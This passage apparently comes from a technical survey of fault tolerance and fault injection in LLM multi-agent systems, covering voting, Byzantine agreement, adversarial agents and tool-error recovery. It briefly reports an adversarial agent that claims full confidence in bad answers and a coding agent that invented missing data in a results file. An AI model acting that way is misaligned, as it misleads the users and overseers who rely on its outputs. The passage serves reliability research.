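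Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their design tolerates a correlation *ρ* of up to about 0.99. Their expression gives the smallest acceptable value of 1 − *ρ*, but they mistakenly read it as the largest acceptable value of *ρ*. With 13 agents, the largest correlation that meets the target is about 0.00005.

Under the rule for adding agents, if four of the first five agents give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it and never consults the other eight. This would happen on about 30 in a million questions with two possible answers, even if errors were fully independent.

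Voting may still be worth using, since 4,000 errors per million is far fewer than the 50,000 a single agent would make. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias all the agents share, but their evidence doesn't support the claim of 3.4 errors per million.

### Byzantine agreement

An agent under an attacker's control has no natural error rate, because the attacker chooses when it errs. In the theory of Byzantine agreement, researchers do not assign probabilities to faults. They assume that at most *f* participants are faulty and ask whether the others can agree no matter what those *f* do. Lamport and colleagues require all loyal lieutenants to obey the same order and, if the commander is loyal, to obey the order he sent.

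Three generals can't meet these conditions if one of them is a traitor. If the commander tells a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant says the order was "retreat", the first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and told the other lieutenant to retreat, that lieutenant retreats by the same reasoning, and the two loyal lieutenants obey different orders.

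With unsigned messages, at least 3*f* + 1 participants are needed to cope with *f* traitors. This follows from the fact that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. If 3*f* participants could cope with *f* traitors, three generals could each simulate *f* participants. One traitor among the three would control only *f* simulated participants, so the generals could cope with him, which contradicts the three-general result.

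Many practical protocols tolerate up to *f* dishonest participants out of 3*f* + 1 by requiring 2*f* + 1 votes for a decision. Any two groups of that size share at least *f* + 1 members, at least one of whom is honest. Honest participants don't vote for conflicting decisions, so two such decisions can't both pass.

Patel and colleagues say that their system needs only 2*f* + 1 agents because a model's errors resemble crashes. In the classical scheme, a wrong answer is a value fault, not a crash. In their design, 2*f* + 1 agents can still outvote *f* wrong answers because one trusted program collects all the answers and no agent can send different answers to different voters.

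### Honest agents that make mistakes

Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting assumes all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Language-model agents often produce different outputs from the same input. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) examines what happens to Byzantine protocols when the judges of whether an action is acceptable are models whose output varies randomly.

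Suppose four agents, the minimum needed to tolerate one faulty agent (*f* = 1), vote on a yes-or-no question that takes three matching votes to settle. One agent always votes for the wrong answer, and the three honest agents each err 20% of the time, independently.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer passes | All three honest agents are right | 51.2% |
| No decision | Exactly one honest agent errs, so the vote is tied | 38.4% |
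| Wrong answer passes | At least two honest agents err | 10.4% |

The protocol works as designed, since it never passes both answers. Yet the user gets the right answer only about half the time.

A count of faulty agents also does not show why they are faulty. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that agents with different prompts may share a model family and its weaknesses, and proposes choosing voters by how strongly their errors correlate.

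### Byzantine experiments with language models

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents stayed accurate with six "Byzantine" members, beyond the classical limit of two. Each agent gave its answer a confidence score and adopted neighbours' answers that had higher scores. The group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence.

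However, the six agents ran on a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, and tried to answer correctly, so they were not traitors. In a preliminary test on mathematics problems, 63% of the agents in a fully connected group were right before they exchanged any messages. If six of the seven had been lying, at most 14% could have been right. Each test also used only ten questions, which the researchers picked because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly.

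The results depended heavily on the measure of confidence. When fully connected agents stated their own confidence, the group was right on 90% of the mathematics questions but only 30% of the questions about handling sensitive requests. When confidence came from a classifier trained to predict correctness from a model's internal activity, the group was right every time. These experiments show that a group can pick out a competent member if it has a good signal of competence, but not that it can withstand worst-case behaviour.

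*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* retested the method with an agent that sent bad answers and reported complete confidence. One such agent among seven cut average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions from 69.0% to 14.3%. The paper proposes that each agent score its neighbours' answers itself and discard the lowest-scoring ones, which kept accuracy at about 69.5%. This defence depends on the agents' judgement, since an overconfident agent may discard correct answers. The paper tested only one kind of attack.

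*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) addresses a different weakness, the reliance on a single leader. In many designs the agents vote on one leader's proposal, so a series of faulty leaders causes long delays, and an honest but weak leader can get a poor answer accepted. The paper's system has no leader, and evaluator agents score the answers instead.

Agents can also fail to agree with no traitor present. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number and asked the group to settle on any one of those numbers within 50 rounds. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Larger groups did worse, and most failures were timeouts. Mentioning that traitors might exist cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both models are fairly small, so newer ones may do better.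 Engineers can avoid much of the problem by running the agreement protocol in ordinary code and asking the agents only for their answers.

### Matching the model to the fault

| Fault in the shop system | Suitable model | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The network occasionally loses a message | Independent failures | Failure rate per message |
| The model provider has an outage, or all agents read the same faulty guide | Common cause | How often the cause strikes, and which agents it affects |
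| The model misreads certain kinds of question | Varying difficulty | How error rates differ between questions |
| An attacker takes control of the worker | Byzantine | The largest number of agents an attacker could control |

Real systems often need a combination of failure models. Malicious text that takes over one agent will probably work on others that run on the same model, so a shared weakness can push the number of faulty agents past *f* in one step.

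An experimenter who injects faults separately for each agent assumes that agents fail independently, so a voting system will look more reliable than it would in use. Testing shared causes requires injecting the same fault into several agents in the same run. Setting a realistic rate for these shared faults requires records of which agents failed together, and MAST's shares of labels don't contain that information.

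## How a fault-injection experiment is set up and measured

A fault-injection experiment has to separate the effect of the fault from the differences that arise between agents' runs anyway.

### Delivering the fault

The experimenter first chooses the fault's type, place, time and persistence. In the shop system, the fault might cut a list of 42 orders to 30 (type) while the list passes from the worker to the verifier (place), the first time the worker sends a list (time), and only once (persistence). If the verifier requests the list again, it gets all 42 orders, whereas with a persistent fault it would get the same 30.

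*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets users write these choices as rules. A rule can specify the phase of work, the sender and the receiver, and the tool applies the fault to any message, tool call or model call that matches. Zhou and colleagues instead chose three fixed points: the request for work, the returned tool result and the hand-over of evidence. They left out the first dispatch of the task because losing it can stop the agents from starting.

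The software that makes the change is an interceptor, which sits between sender and receiver. Zhou and colleagues define it as a function:

φ(*m*, *S*) → (*m*′, *S*′)

Here *m* is the original message, *S* is the relevant state of the system, and *m*′ and *S*′ are the altered versions. The function also depends on the kind of fault and its settings, such as how many rows to keep. Truncating the list changes only *m*. Delaying a message or replacing it with an old one also involves *S*, which includes the queue and the earlier messages. In clean runs, messages pass through the same interceptor, which returns (*m*, *S*) unchanged, so any side effect of interception, such as a slight slowdown, appears in both clean and faulty runs.

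A scheduled fault may never arrive, because the run can end before the worker sends its list. Zhou and colleagues compared each original message with the delivered one and found that 15,882 of 16,200 scheduled faults had arrived. They excluded the other 318 runs from their analysis of the faults' effects. Jia and colleagues report that 99% of their injections succeeded, and they repeated the runs in which the model that wrote the faults had produced unusable output.

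Once a fault has arrived, Zhou and colleagues separately record whether it had any effect inside the system, such as a later agent accepting the altered information, and whether the task failed. The task still succeeded in about a tenth of the runs with a recorded effect.

### Measures of damage

Suppose the shop's developers have 100 test questions, and the system answers 80 correctly in a clean run. They then repeat the test with the truncation fault. The fault reaches 72 of those 80 questions, and the system fails on 18 of the 72. On the other 8, the worker never sends a list, and the system succeeds again.

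Zhou and colleagues measure damage by clean-conditional loss:

loss = (runs that the fault reached and that failed, but whose matched clean run succeeded) / (runs that the fault reached and whose matched clean run succeeded)

In the example this is 18/72, or 25%. Jia and colleagues use a robustness score, which divides the number of tasks that succeed under the fault by the number that succeeded without it. In the example the score is 62/80, or 77.5%, a loss of only 22.5%.

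Both measures leave out the 20 questions that the system got wrong without any fault, but only the 22.5% includes the 8 questions that the fault never reached. The 25% estimates the damage when the fault does reach a question, which is what a developer needs when comparing two verifiers. The 22.5% also depends on how often the fault reaches the questions in this set. If the 8 runs that the fault never reached had crashed early for unrelated reasons, the score would fall to 54/80 and the apparent loss would rise to 32.5%, even though the fault had done no more harm.

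Neither measure shows whether anything raised an alarm. Zhou and colleagues found 1,722 silent failures, or 20.7% of the failures with complete detection records and 15.6% of all injected runs with such records. The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. Suppose 6 of the shop's 18 failures are silent, and the developers add a retry that prevents the other 12. The silent share of failures rises from 33% to 100%, even though the system is more reliable and has as many silent failures per run as before.

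Jia and colleagues also measure how the agents respond. Their detection rate, which they call the occurrence rate, is the share of injected tasks in which the system detects something abnormal and reacts. The local-repair rate is the share of those reactions that correct the immediate error, and the final-success rate is the share of tasks with a reaction that end successfully. The table shows all these measures for the shop, with invented numbers for the reactions.

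| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness score | 62 successes / 80 clean successes | 77.5% |
| Clean-conditional loss | 18 failures / 72 clean successes that the fault reached | 25% |
| Silent-failure rate | 6 silent failures / 18 failures | 33% |
| Detection rate | 36 reactions / 72 injected tasks | 50% |
| Local-repair rate | 27 repairs / 36 reactions | 75% |
| Final-success rate | 24 successes / 36 reactions | 67% |

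The final-success rate does not show whether reacting helped. In this example the system succeeded on 54 of the 72 tasks, so it must have succeeded on 30 of the 36 (83%) in which it did not react. The agents may have reacted to the more damaging faults.

The detection rate can also overstate how often agents catch errors. Jia and colleagues report a rate of 100% for a fault that told agents to trust each other blindly, because any change to an agent's instructions counts as triggering a prompt-level response. Yet in most failures of one system running on GPT-5, the judging agent accepted the errors without triggering a correction.

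### Failures that would have happened anyway

Both the 25% and the 22.5% depend on the assumption that the system would answer the same 80 questions correctly if it ran again without a fault. A system might instead always answer 64 of the 100 questions correctly, answer each of another 32 correctly half the time, and never answer the other 4 correctly. If its first clean run produces 64 + 16 = 80 successes, about 8 of those 16 will fail in a second clean run, which is 10% of the 80. The overall success rate stays at about 80%, because about 8 questions that failed the first time now succeed. Neither measure counts those gains, because both include only questions that succeeded in the first run.

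A harmless fault would therefore appear to cause a loss of about 10%. Subtracting this reduces the 25% to about 15% and the 22.5% to about 12.5%. The sample is also small, so even without the selection problem, 18 failures in 72 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 36%.

Real agents vary enough between runs for this to matter. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent under the same configuration. Of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so a stable average can hide frequent switching between success and failure on individual tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agent configurations five times each. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and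 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial success and failure.

Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words, does not eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that success rates from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Jia and colleagues ran each clean task once, so a fault that did no harm could still produce a robustness score in the low nineties through run-to-run variation.

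The simplest remedy is to repeat the clean runs as well and compare success rates over all the tasks, including those that failed at first. Researchers can also use one clean run to select tasks and another for the comparison. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes running each baseline three times to estimate the normal variation, then judging single runs of a modified agent against it. This assumes that the modification doesn't change how much results vary, but a fault that makes an agent behave erratically may do so.

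Measurements of running time have the same problem. Seyedghorban and colleagues define amplification as the extra running time a fault causes, divided by the injected delay. Delaying one model call by a second in ChatDev, a simulated software company, gave a mean amplification of 48.1 and a median of 13.9. They interpret this as a small delay spreading through later interactions. But a delay doesn't change the text of any message unless it causes a timeout, and ChatDev's runs probably vary in length anyway. If two clean runs differ by 30 seconds, dividing that difference by the one-second delay gives an amplification of 30. Comparing clean runs with one another would show how much of the effect comes from the delay.

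### Rerunning with one step changed

Replaying the part of the run before the fault removes some of this variation. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records every tool response during a clean run. It then runs the agent again and returns the stored responses whenever the agent makes the same calls, except for one response that it alters. If the agent then makes a new call, it gets a live response. Developers can add a fix, such as a retry, and test it against the same fault.

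Mazumder and Lia reran 36 scenarios and got identical pass or fail results. They conclude that differences between runs come from the fault and not from noise. This is good evidence for the scenarios they repeated, but keeping tool responses fixed does not make the model's own output deterministic, so a less consistent agent's results could still vary between reruns.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue for this kind of test whenever someone claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. In an executed counterfactual, the researcher restores the system to a point partway through the run, changes only the history that the agent sees, and lets it continue. A person or model that only reads the finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside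 it. To test whether the truncated list caused the verifier's approval, for example, the developers could restore the system to the moment before the verifier read the list and give the verifier all 42 rows.

The same method can test other explanations. Researchers can replace the history with harmless text of equal length to check whether length alone causes the problem, or they can attribute the same words to a different source. Chen and colleagues, cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model's rate of explicitly correcting the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

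If the error has already changed something outside the conversation, correcting the history is not enough. Suppose the worker marked 12 orders as "cancelled" by mistake. If the developers deleted this from its history, the orders would still be marked as cancelled in the database, a mismatch that might never arise in use. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the developers have to restart from before it happened.

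Restoring a run exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed, and saving that position removed every difference.

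Checking the copies against each other would have missed the problem, and so would checking the final results, which were always the same because the program retried until it succeeded. Models hosted by another company may also respond differently to the same request. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model again with the same random seed, none of the four comparable responses matched. When responses vary like this, researchers have to continue each version many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

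Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, continued each run from a shared starting point in three ways: unchanged, with one coordination rule broken, and with the rule restored to check that the damage disappears with the fault. In one task, two independent reports supported the right answer, and two copies of a single news story supported a wrong one. With the rule broken, the system counted the copies as independent evidence, but the agent that combined the reports detected the duplication and answered correctly. Han found correct answers in 43 of 72 runs with a broken rule for admitting evidence, and in 58 of 72 after raising the limit on the model's output length. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the agents coordinated as intended.

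### Whether the agent had evidence against the fault

When an agent acts on injected false information, researchers can justifiably say it ignored the evidence only if it had seen contrary evidence before it acted. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement evidential validity.

One injected fault blocks a change to a flight reservation while the tool reports success. An agent can discover the problem by rereading the reservation. If it tells the customer that the flight has changed before rereading it, the agent has relied on a false report but has not ignored any evidence.

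He et al. therefore record when the agent first uses the affected information and when it has seen enough evidence to refute the false version. This evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false report, concern the same item and the same request or point in time, and be unaffected by the injection. It must also be sufficient. For example, a product record that lists the available sizes does not refute a wrong size in an order until the agent knows which variant the customer ordered.

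The benchmark has 120 cases in simulated airline and retail customer service. For each case, He and colleagues showed that an agent could find the contrary evidence in time with its normal tools. They tested five agent configurations and gave each one a faulted case only if it had first solved the task without the fault. The fault took effect in 1,189 of the 1,191 faulted runs.

The main analysis of the blocked reservation change uses 141 runs, one for each combination of case and configuration.

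| When contrary evidence arrived | Runs | Runs in which the agent relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the information | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false report in 101 runs. They saw contrary evidence in 44 of those, but in only 17 did they see it before they first relied on the report. The other 84 runs can't be used to judge how agents respond to contrary evidence, because the agents didn't have it when they first relied on the report. One configuration, running on deepseek-v4-pro, relied on the report in all 30 of its runs and never saw contrary evidence. Its 100% rate shows a failure to check, which needs a different remedy from a failure to respond to contradictions.

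The table also can't prove that seeing evidence early prevented mistakes, because the agents decided whether to check, and more careful agents may both check more often and make fewer mistakes. He and colleagues partly addressed this by removing a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. The number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. The cue therefore mattered, but they do not claim to have shown that the arrival of evidence was the reason.

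Another fault does justify the stronger conclusion. He et al. changed the date of a return flight to one before the outbound flight, and left the outbound date visible in the same tool reply. In all 149 runs in the main analysis, the agents received both dates and relied on the false one.

The timing of the evidence also affects what counts as recovery. The agent still endorsed the false report at the end in 14 of the 17 runs with timely evidence, but in only 1 of the 27 runs with late evidence. The runs with late evidence would therefore score better on a measure based only on the agent's final position, although the agents in those runs had already relied on the false report. He and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided the mistake, later changed its position, and undid any damage.

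### Keeping the injection record out of the diagnosis

He and colleagues also used a language model to judge transcripts, and gave it a description of the injected fault and the evidence that could refute it. When the agent received false information but did not rely on it, the judge wrongly reported reliance in 16 of the 20 runs for which it gave a verdict, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. The judge was often detecting the presence of a fault rather than the agent's reliance on it.

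Han kept the record of the injection separate because an engineer investigating a live failure has only the records of the run. A diagnosis that relied on knowing which rule the experimenter broke would not work in live use. Han therefore did not tell the diagnosing model which rule was the target, which version of the run it was given or what the correct answer was. Han also fixed the model's diagnoses before comparing them with the true fault.

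The diagnosis of a violation can be "supported", "ruled out" or "unknown". In the example with the copied news story, the log of accepted reports shows that the rule failed. The public conversation alone is consistent with the rule having held or failed, so the right diagnosis from it is "unknown". Removing records can turn a definite diagnosis into "unknown", but should never turn "supported" into "ruled out".

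The diagnosing model identified 26% of the broken rules from public outputs and 63% when it could also read internal records. But more information did not make it cautious enough. In another test, Han removed decisive records from 768 sets of evidence, so "unknown" was the only justified answer. With a general prompt, the model still gave a definite answer for 576 of them.

The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues records the details of an injected fault in the trace entry for the affected message or call. This makes it easy to compare a faulty run with a clean one, but anyone who uses those traces to test whether a model can diagnose faults has to remove the fault labels first.

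## Injecting faults into model calls, tools and messages

An agent receives text from its language model, its tools and other agents. An interface fault is a fault in this text or its delivery, not in the agent's own reasoning. These faults are the easiest to design by hand, because a program can delay, cut or replace text without using any information about the task.

### Faults in model calls

Agent systems usually send requests to their models over HTTP. AgentChaos, a tool released in 2026, modifies the software that sends these requests while the agent system is running. It can then change the model's reply before the agent reads it, and developers don't have to edit the agent system's code. *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, from AgentChaos, lists six types of fault.

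| Fault | Classical class | What reaches the agent | Example of a real cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Crash | A server error | Overloaded server |
| Timeout | Crash | No answer in time | Network congestion |
| Empty | Omission | A reply with nothing in it | Safety filter |
| Truncate | Omission | A reply that stops at 30% of its length | Limit on reply length |
| Corrupt | Value | Garbled characters | Mismatched text encodings |
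| Schema | Value | Data in the wrong format, such as a web page | Parsing error |

Each fault can affect either the text of a reply or the tool call that the model requests in it. IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* code repository defines four timing patterns. A single fault affects the first matching call, a burst affects the first three, an intermittent fault affects each call with a probability of 30%, and a persistent fault affects every call. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* similarly distinguishes between transient, intermittent and permanent faults.

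AgentChaos combines six fault types, two targets and four timing patterns into 48 configurations. It adds eight compound cases that imitate more specific incidents, such as a cache that returns the previous reply. Another nine positional cases vary when the fault occurs during a run, bringing the total to 65. After each run, the software checks whether the fault occurred and drops the task if it did not.

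The researchers rebuilt five agent systems on the same Google framework and ran them with and without faults. They measured the drop in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, averaged over the fault configurations. The drops below are in percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model.

| System | Design | Programming (HumanEval) | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
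|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline of five agents | 48.6 | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| MAD | Debate among four agents | 24.2 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| AutoGen | Conversation between two agents | 19.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| EvoMAC | Four agents that repeatedly revise their work | 18.5 | 13.6 | 15.9 |

Each agent in MapCoder builds on the previous agent's output, so an early fault affects every later step. According to AgentChaos, a single early fault cut the success rate of pipeline systems by up to 83.9 percentage points.

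The fifth system, a single agent called Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 percentage points. This does not show that one agent is safer than several, because Mini-SE ran on different tasks (software repairs from SWE-bench Pro), and the size of a drop also depends on how many tasks a system could solve to begin with.

### Why truncation does more harm than a crash

Truncation caused larger drops than the other five fault types. The next agent may build on a truncated reply because it still looks like a reply, whereas a server error is obvious and the standard remedy is to resend the request. For example, if the shop's planner requests Norwegian orders and the text stops before the date and status, the worker may count every order ever placed from Norway.

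Truncation was also the hardest fault to trace. Existing diagnostic methods identified it only 4.3% of the time, although their accuracy across all fault types reached about 50%. Developers who see the resulting failures tend to blame the model's ability.

In the AgentChaos results, garbled characters were the only fault in a reply's text that lowered scores by less than 7 points. They are a value fault, so this does not fit the AgentChaos documentation, which ranks crashes as the easiest faults to detect, then omissions, then value faults, and calls value faults the most dangerous in practice. Perhaps the models could still read the garbled text, or recognised that it was damaged. The more dangerous faults remove something the next agent needs and leave no sign that it is missing.

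AgentChaos probably makes crashes look more harmful than they are because of how it injects them. In the package's sample trace, an injected server error replaces the model's answer with the text "[API ERROR] HTTP 500: Internal Server Error.". A real server error carries a status code, and many client libraries retry automatically when they receive one, before the agent sees anything. If AgentChaos delivers all its server errors as text, it bypasses these retries, and the gap in harm between truncation and crashes would be larger in normal use.

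Faults in tool replies show a similar contrast. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on ten scenarios for each of twelve faults. The agents passed 92% of runs in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only 48% of runs in which it returned bad data.

### Does the design or the model determine robustness?

AgentChaos claims that the systems rank in the same order of robustness with all four underlying models, and concludes that architecture, not the model's capability, determines a system's robustness. Its HumanEval results contradict the claim about ranking. The table ranks the systems for each model and gives the drop in percentage points.

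| Model | Most fragile | Second | Third | Least fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MapCoder, 48.6 | MAD, 24.2 | AutoGen, 19.4 | EvoMAC, 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | MapCoder, 49.3 | EvoMAC, 23.5 | AutoGen, 21.4 | MAD, 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MapCoder, 46.5 | EvoMAC, 19.9 | MAD, 17.7 | AutoGen, 15.4 |
| Seed-1.8 | MapCoder, 46.8 | EvoMAC, 20.6 | AutoGen, 20.0 | MAD, 19.1 |

Only MapCoder has the same fragility rank with all four models. EvoMAC is the least fragile system with Claude but the second most fragile with the other three models, and MAD moves almost as far in the opposite direction. With Seed-1.8, only 1.4 points separate these three systems, so their order with that model may be noise.

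The results still support a weaker claim, that MapCoder is fragile whichever model it uses. It lost at least 24 points more than any other system with every model, and changing the model altered its loss by less than 3 points. Because MapCoder is the only pipeline in the comparison, the experiment can't show whether the fragility comes from the pipeline structure or from something specific to MapCoder.

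### Faults in messages between agents

Jia and colleagues include messages between agents as one part of a wider set of faults, while Zhou and colleagues studied only those messages. Their taxonomy separates the place where a disturbance starts from what the receiving agent sees. They collected 57 descriptions of faults and effects from 31 standards and studies and merged them into 29 categories. Twenty of these are disturbances in the network, from interference on a cable to a dropped connection. Two cover the consequences for the system, which may stop working properly or accept bad evidence and plans. The other seven describe what reaches the receiving agent.

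| What the receiver sees | In the shop example |
|---|---|
| A late message | The count arrives after the verifier's deadline |
| No message | The worker's evidence never arrives |
| A changed meaning | A request about Norway arrives as a request about Sweden |
| Missing or unreadable content | The count arrives without the rows that support it |
| A repeated message | The worker receives the same request twice |
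| An old or misplaced message | The verifier receives the count for February |
| A broken format | The count arrives as a word where the software expects a number |

Zhou and colleagues ran 3,600 tests with lower-level disturbances to see how network trouble appears to an agent. In 36% of the tests, the agents saw none of the symptoms that the researchers were tracking. A fixed delay appeared sometimes as a late message and sometimes as a timeout. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted content, and duplicated packets did not produce duplicated requests, although automatic retries did. A message with a changed meaning is therefore more likely to come from the software that stores, matches and assembles messages than from a noisy network, so experimenters can look there for realistic examples.

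The main experiment bypassed the network and altered the messages directly. The researchers ran 100 tasks in three topologies with three models, three times each, under six faults. One fault removed the request for work. The other five affected the hand-over of evidence, which was missing, late, incomplete, changed in meaning, or replaced by an old message. In extra runs, the researchers also interfered with tool results before they reached the agents.

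Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so the faults did not cause all of these failures. The overall failure rate varied little by kind of fault, from 73.4% for timeouts to 85.5% for incomplete messages.

The type of fault greatly affected whether anybody would notice the failure. Incomplete messages caused 69.6% of all silent failures, and 76.2% of the failures they caused were silent. AgentChaos also found that truncating model replies did a lot of damage that was hard to notice, so the pattern does not depend on one tool or one point of injection.

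The most harmful fault also varied with the task. In the flat topology, changing a message's meaning caused 99.6% of web-shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Incomplete messages caused 53.0% of the shopping tasks and all of the repairs to fail. The scoring rules partly explain this difference. The repair tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, so removing evidence could fail a run even if the repair was sound. In a shopping task, the agent might have completed the purchase before the fault occurred.

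Agents could sometimes replace lost information if they still had a chance to retrieve it again. In one set of administrative web tasks, the researchers removed a tool result during 110 runs of the chain and the hierarchy with one of the models. The agents later received another data table in 82 runs, 74 of which succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the researchers instead removed the final evidence in the same tasks, no agent called a tool again and every run failed.

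### Why the flat topology survived

Under these faults, the flat topology completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy. Its extra path gives the decision agent an undamaged copy of the evidence from before the fault.

The size of the flat topology's advantage therefore depends on where the researchers injected the faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the one hand-over that the extra path bypasses. For missing evidence, the flat topology's success rate was about 66 points higher than the other topologies'. When the researchers removed the request or the tool result, the difference was less than one point, because the fault occurred before the paths split. A failing network connection on the worker's machine could also cut both paths. The experiment shows that a second path helps when it avoids the fault, but 53% is not an estimate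 of how flat systems would perform in use.

The second path also did little to reduce silent failures. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues could match across topologies, moving from the chain to the flat layout cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs. They therefore made up more than half of the remaining failures.

Changing the model helped much less than changing the topology. On the 1,408 combinations of task and fault that the researchers could compare across all the models and topologies, switching models rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the flat topology rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. A model can't use evidence that never reaches it, unless the system lets it ask again. The model mattered more when the evidence survived. In the flat topology, faults ruined between 36.8% and 61.6%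 of otherwise successful runs, depending on the model. The three models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. A stronger model might be better at noticing that a message is incomplete.

### Recovering from tool errors

When a tool returns an error, the agent at least has a signal that something went wrong. It must then repeat the call, change it or give up.

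*ReliabilityBench* compared two single-agent designs. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and a Reflexion agent also reflects on its failures before trying again. With faults in roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls, the ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the Reflexion agent from 35 of 52. The faults lowered success by 7.5% for ReAct and 10.0% for Reflexion, and the paper suggests that self-reflection may amplify the effect of faults.

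The evidence for this is weak. If the two agents were equally good at recovering, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 38 of 47 and 35 of 52 more than one time in ten. The difference between 7.5% and 10.0% is about three runs out of 120.

The comparison of fault types has the same weakness. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial replies and 75 with rate limits, which are temporary refusals from a service that has received too many requests. Rate limits sometimes led agents to abandon tasks they could have finished by waiting. Partial replies did little harm here, unlike truncation in AgentChaos, possibly because an agent working alone can repeat a call whose result looks incomplete, whereas an agent further down a pipeline has only what the previous agent passed on. The benchmark also used simple tasks and older models, Gemini 2.0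 Flash and GPT-4o.

How an error reaches the model can matter as much as its wording. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the value if the error names a wrong one, and stop and tell the user if the tool denies permission.

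Five of the first six models retried a call that had failed temporarily in at most 37% of cases when the error was in the tool's reply, where software normally puts it. When the researchers deleted the failed call from the conversation and described it in the user's message instead, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors.

That change also made Llama models keep going when they should have stopped. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after a permission error 95% of the time with the original layout and 2% of the time with the rewritten one. Stronger wording did not solve the problem. A smaller Llama model called a tool again in all 60 tests despite the instruction "Do not call any tool again." Keeping the failed call in the conversation and putting the same description in a new user message after it raised the rate at which Llama-3.3-70B stopped to 100%.

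Woo and colleagues then built this form into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software had to recognise each kind of error from its text, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of them. A comparison program that knew which fault the experimenters had injected did about 17 to 19 points better, but that information would not be available in ordinary use.

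On another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the change made no measurable difference. Success there depends on the final state after a conversation of several turns, so correcting a single step may not be enough. The software also acts only on text it recognises as an error, so it would pass on an incomplete list, such as 30 orders out of 42, without warning.

In a small test with a coding agent, a service refused access to data that the agent needed. Without the change, the agent wrote a results file without the data in 5 of 12 runs. With the change, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no such file. An agent can therefore turn an obvious interface fault into a semantic one (well-formed content with a false meaning) by inventing the missing data.

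Repeating a call can also do damage. If the shop's agent issues a refund and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may pay the customer twice. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this problem on actions such as updating a support ticket. An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Software can achieve this with the keys that let a receiver discard duplicates.

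In 200 tests in which a crash or a repeated request could duplicate an action, three simpler designs each duplicated it 117 times. A design with keys, a permanent log and a check of the receiving system never did. When Xu removed only the check, there were still no duplicates. But in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened, so it could not tell a customer whether a refund had gone through.

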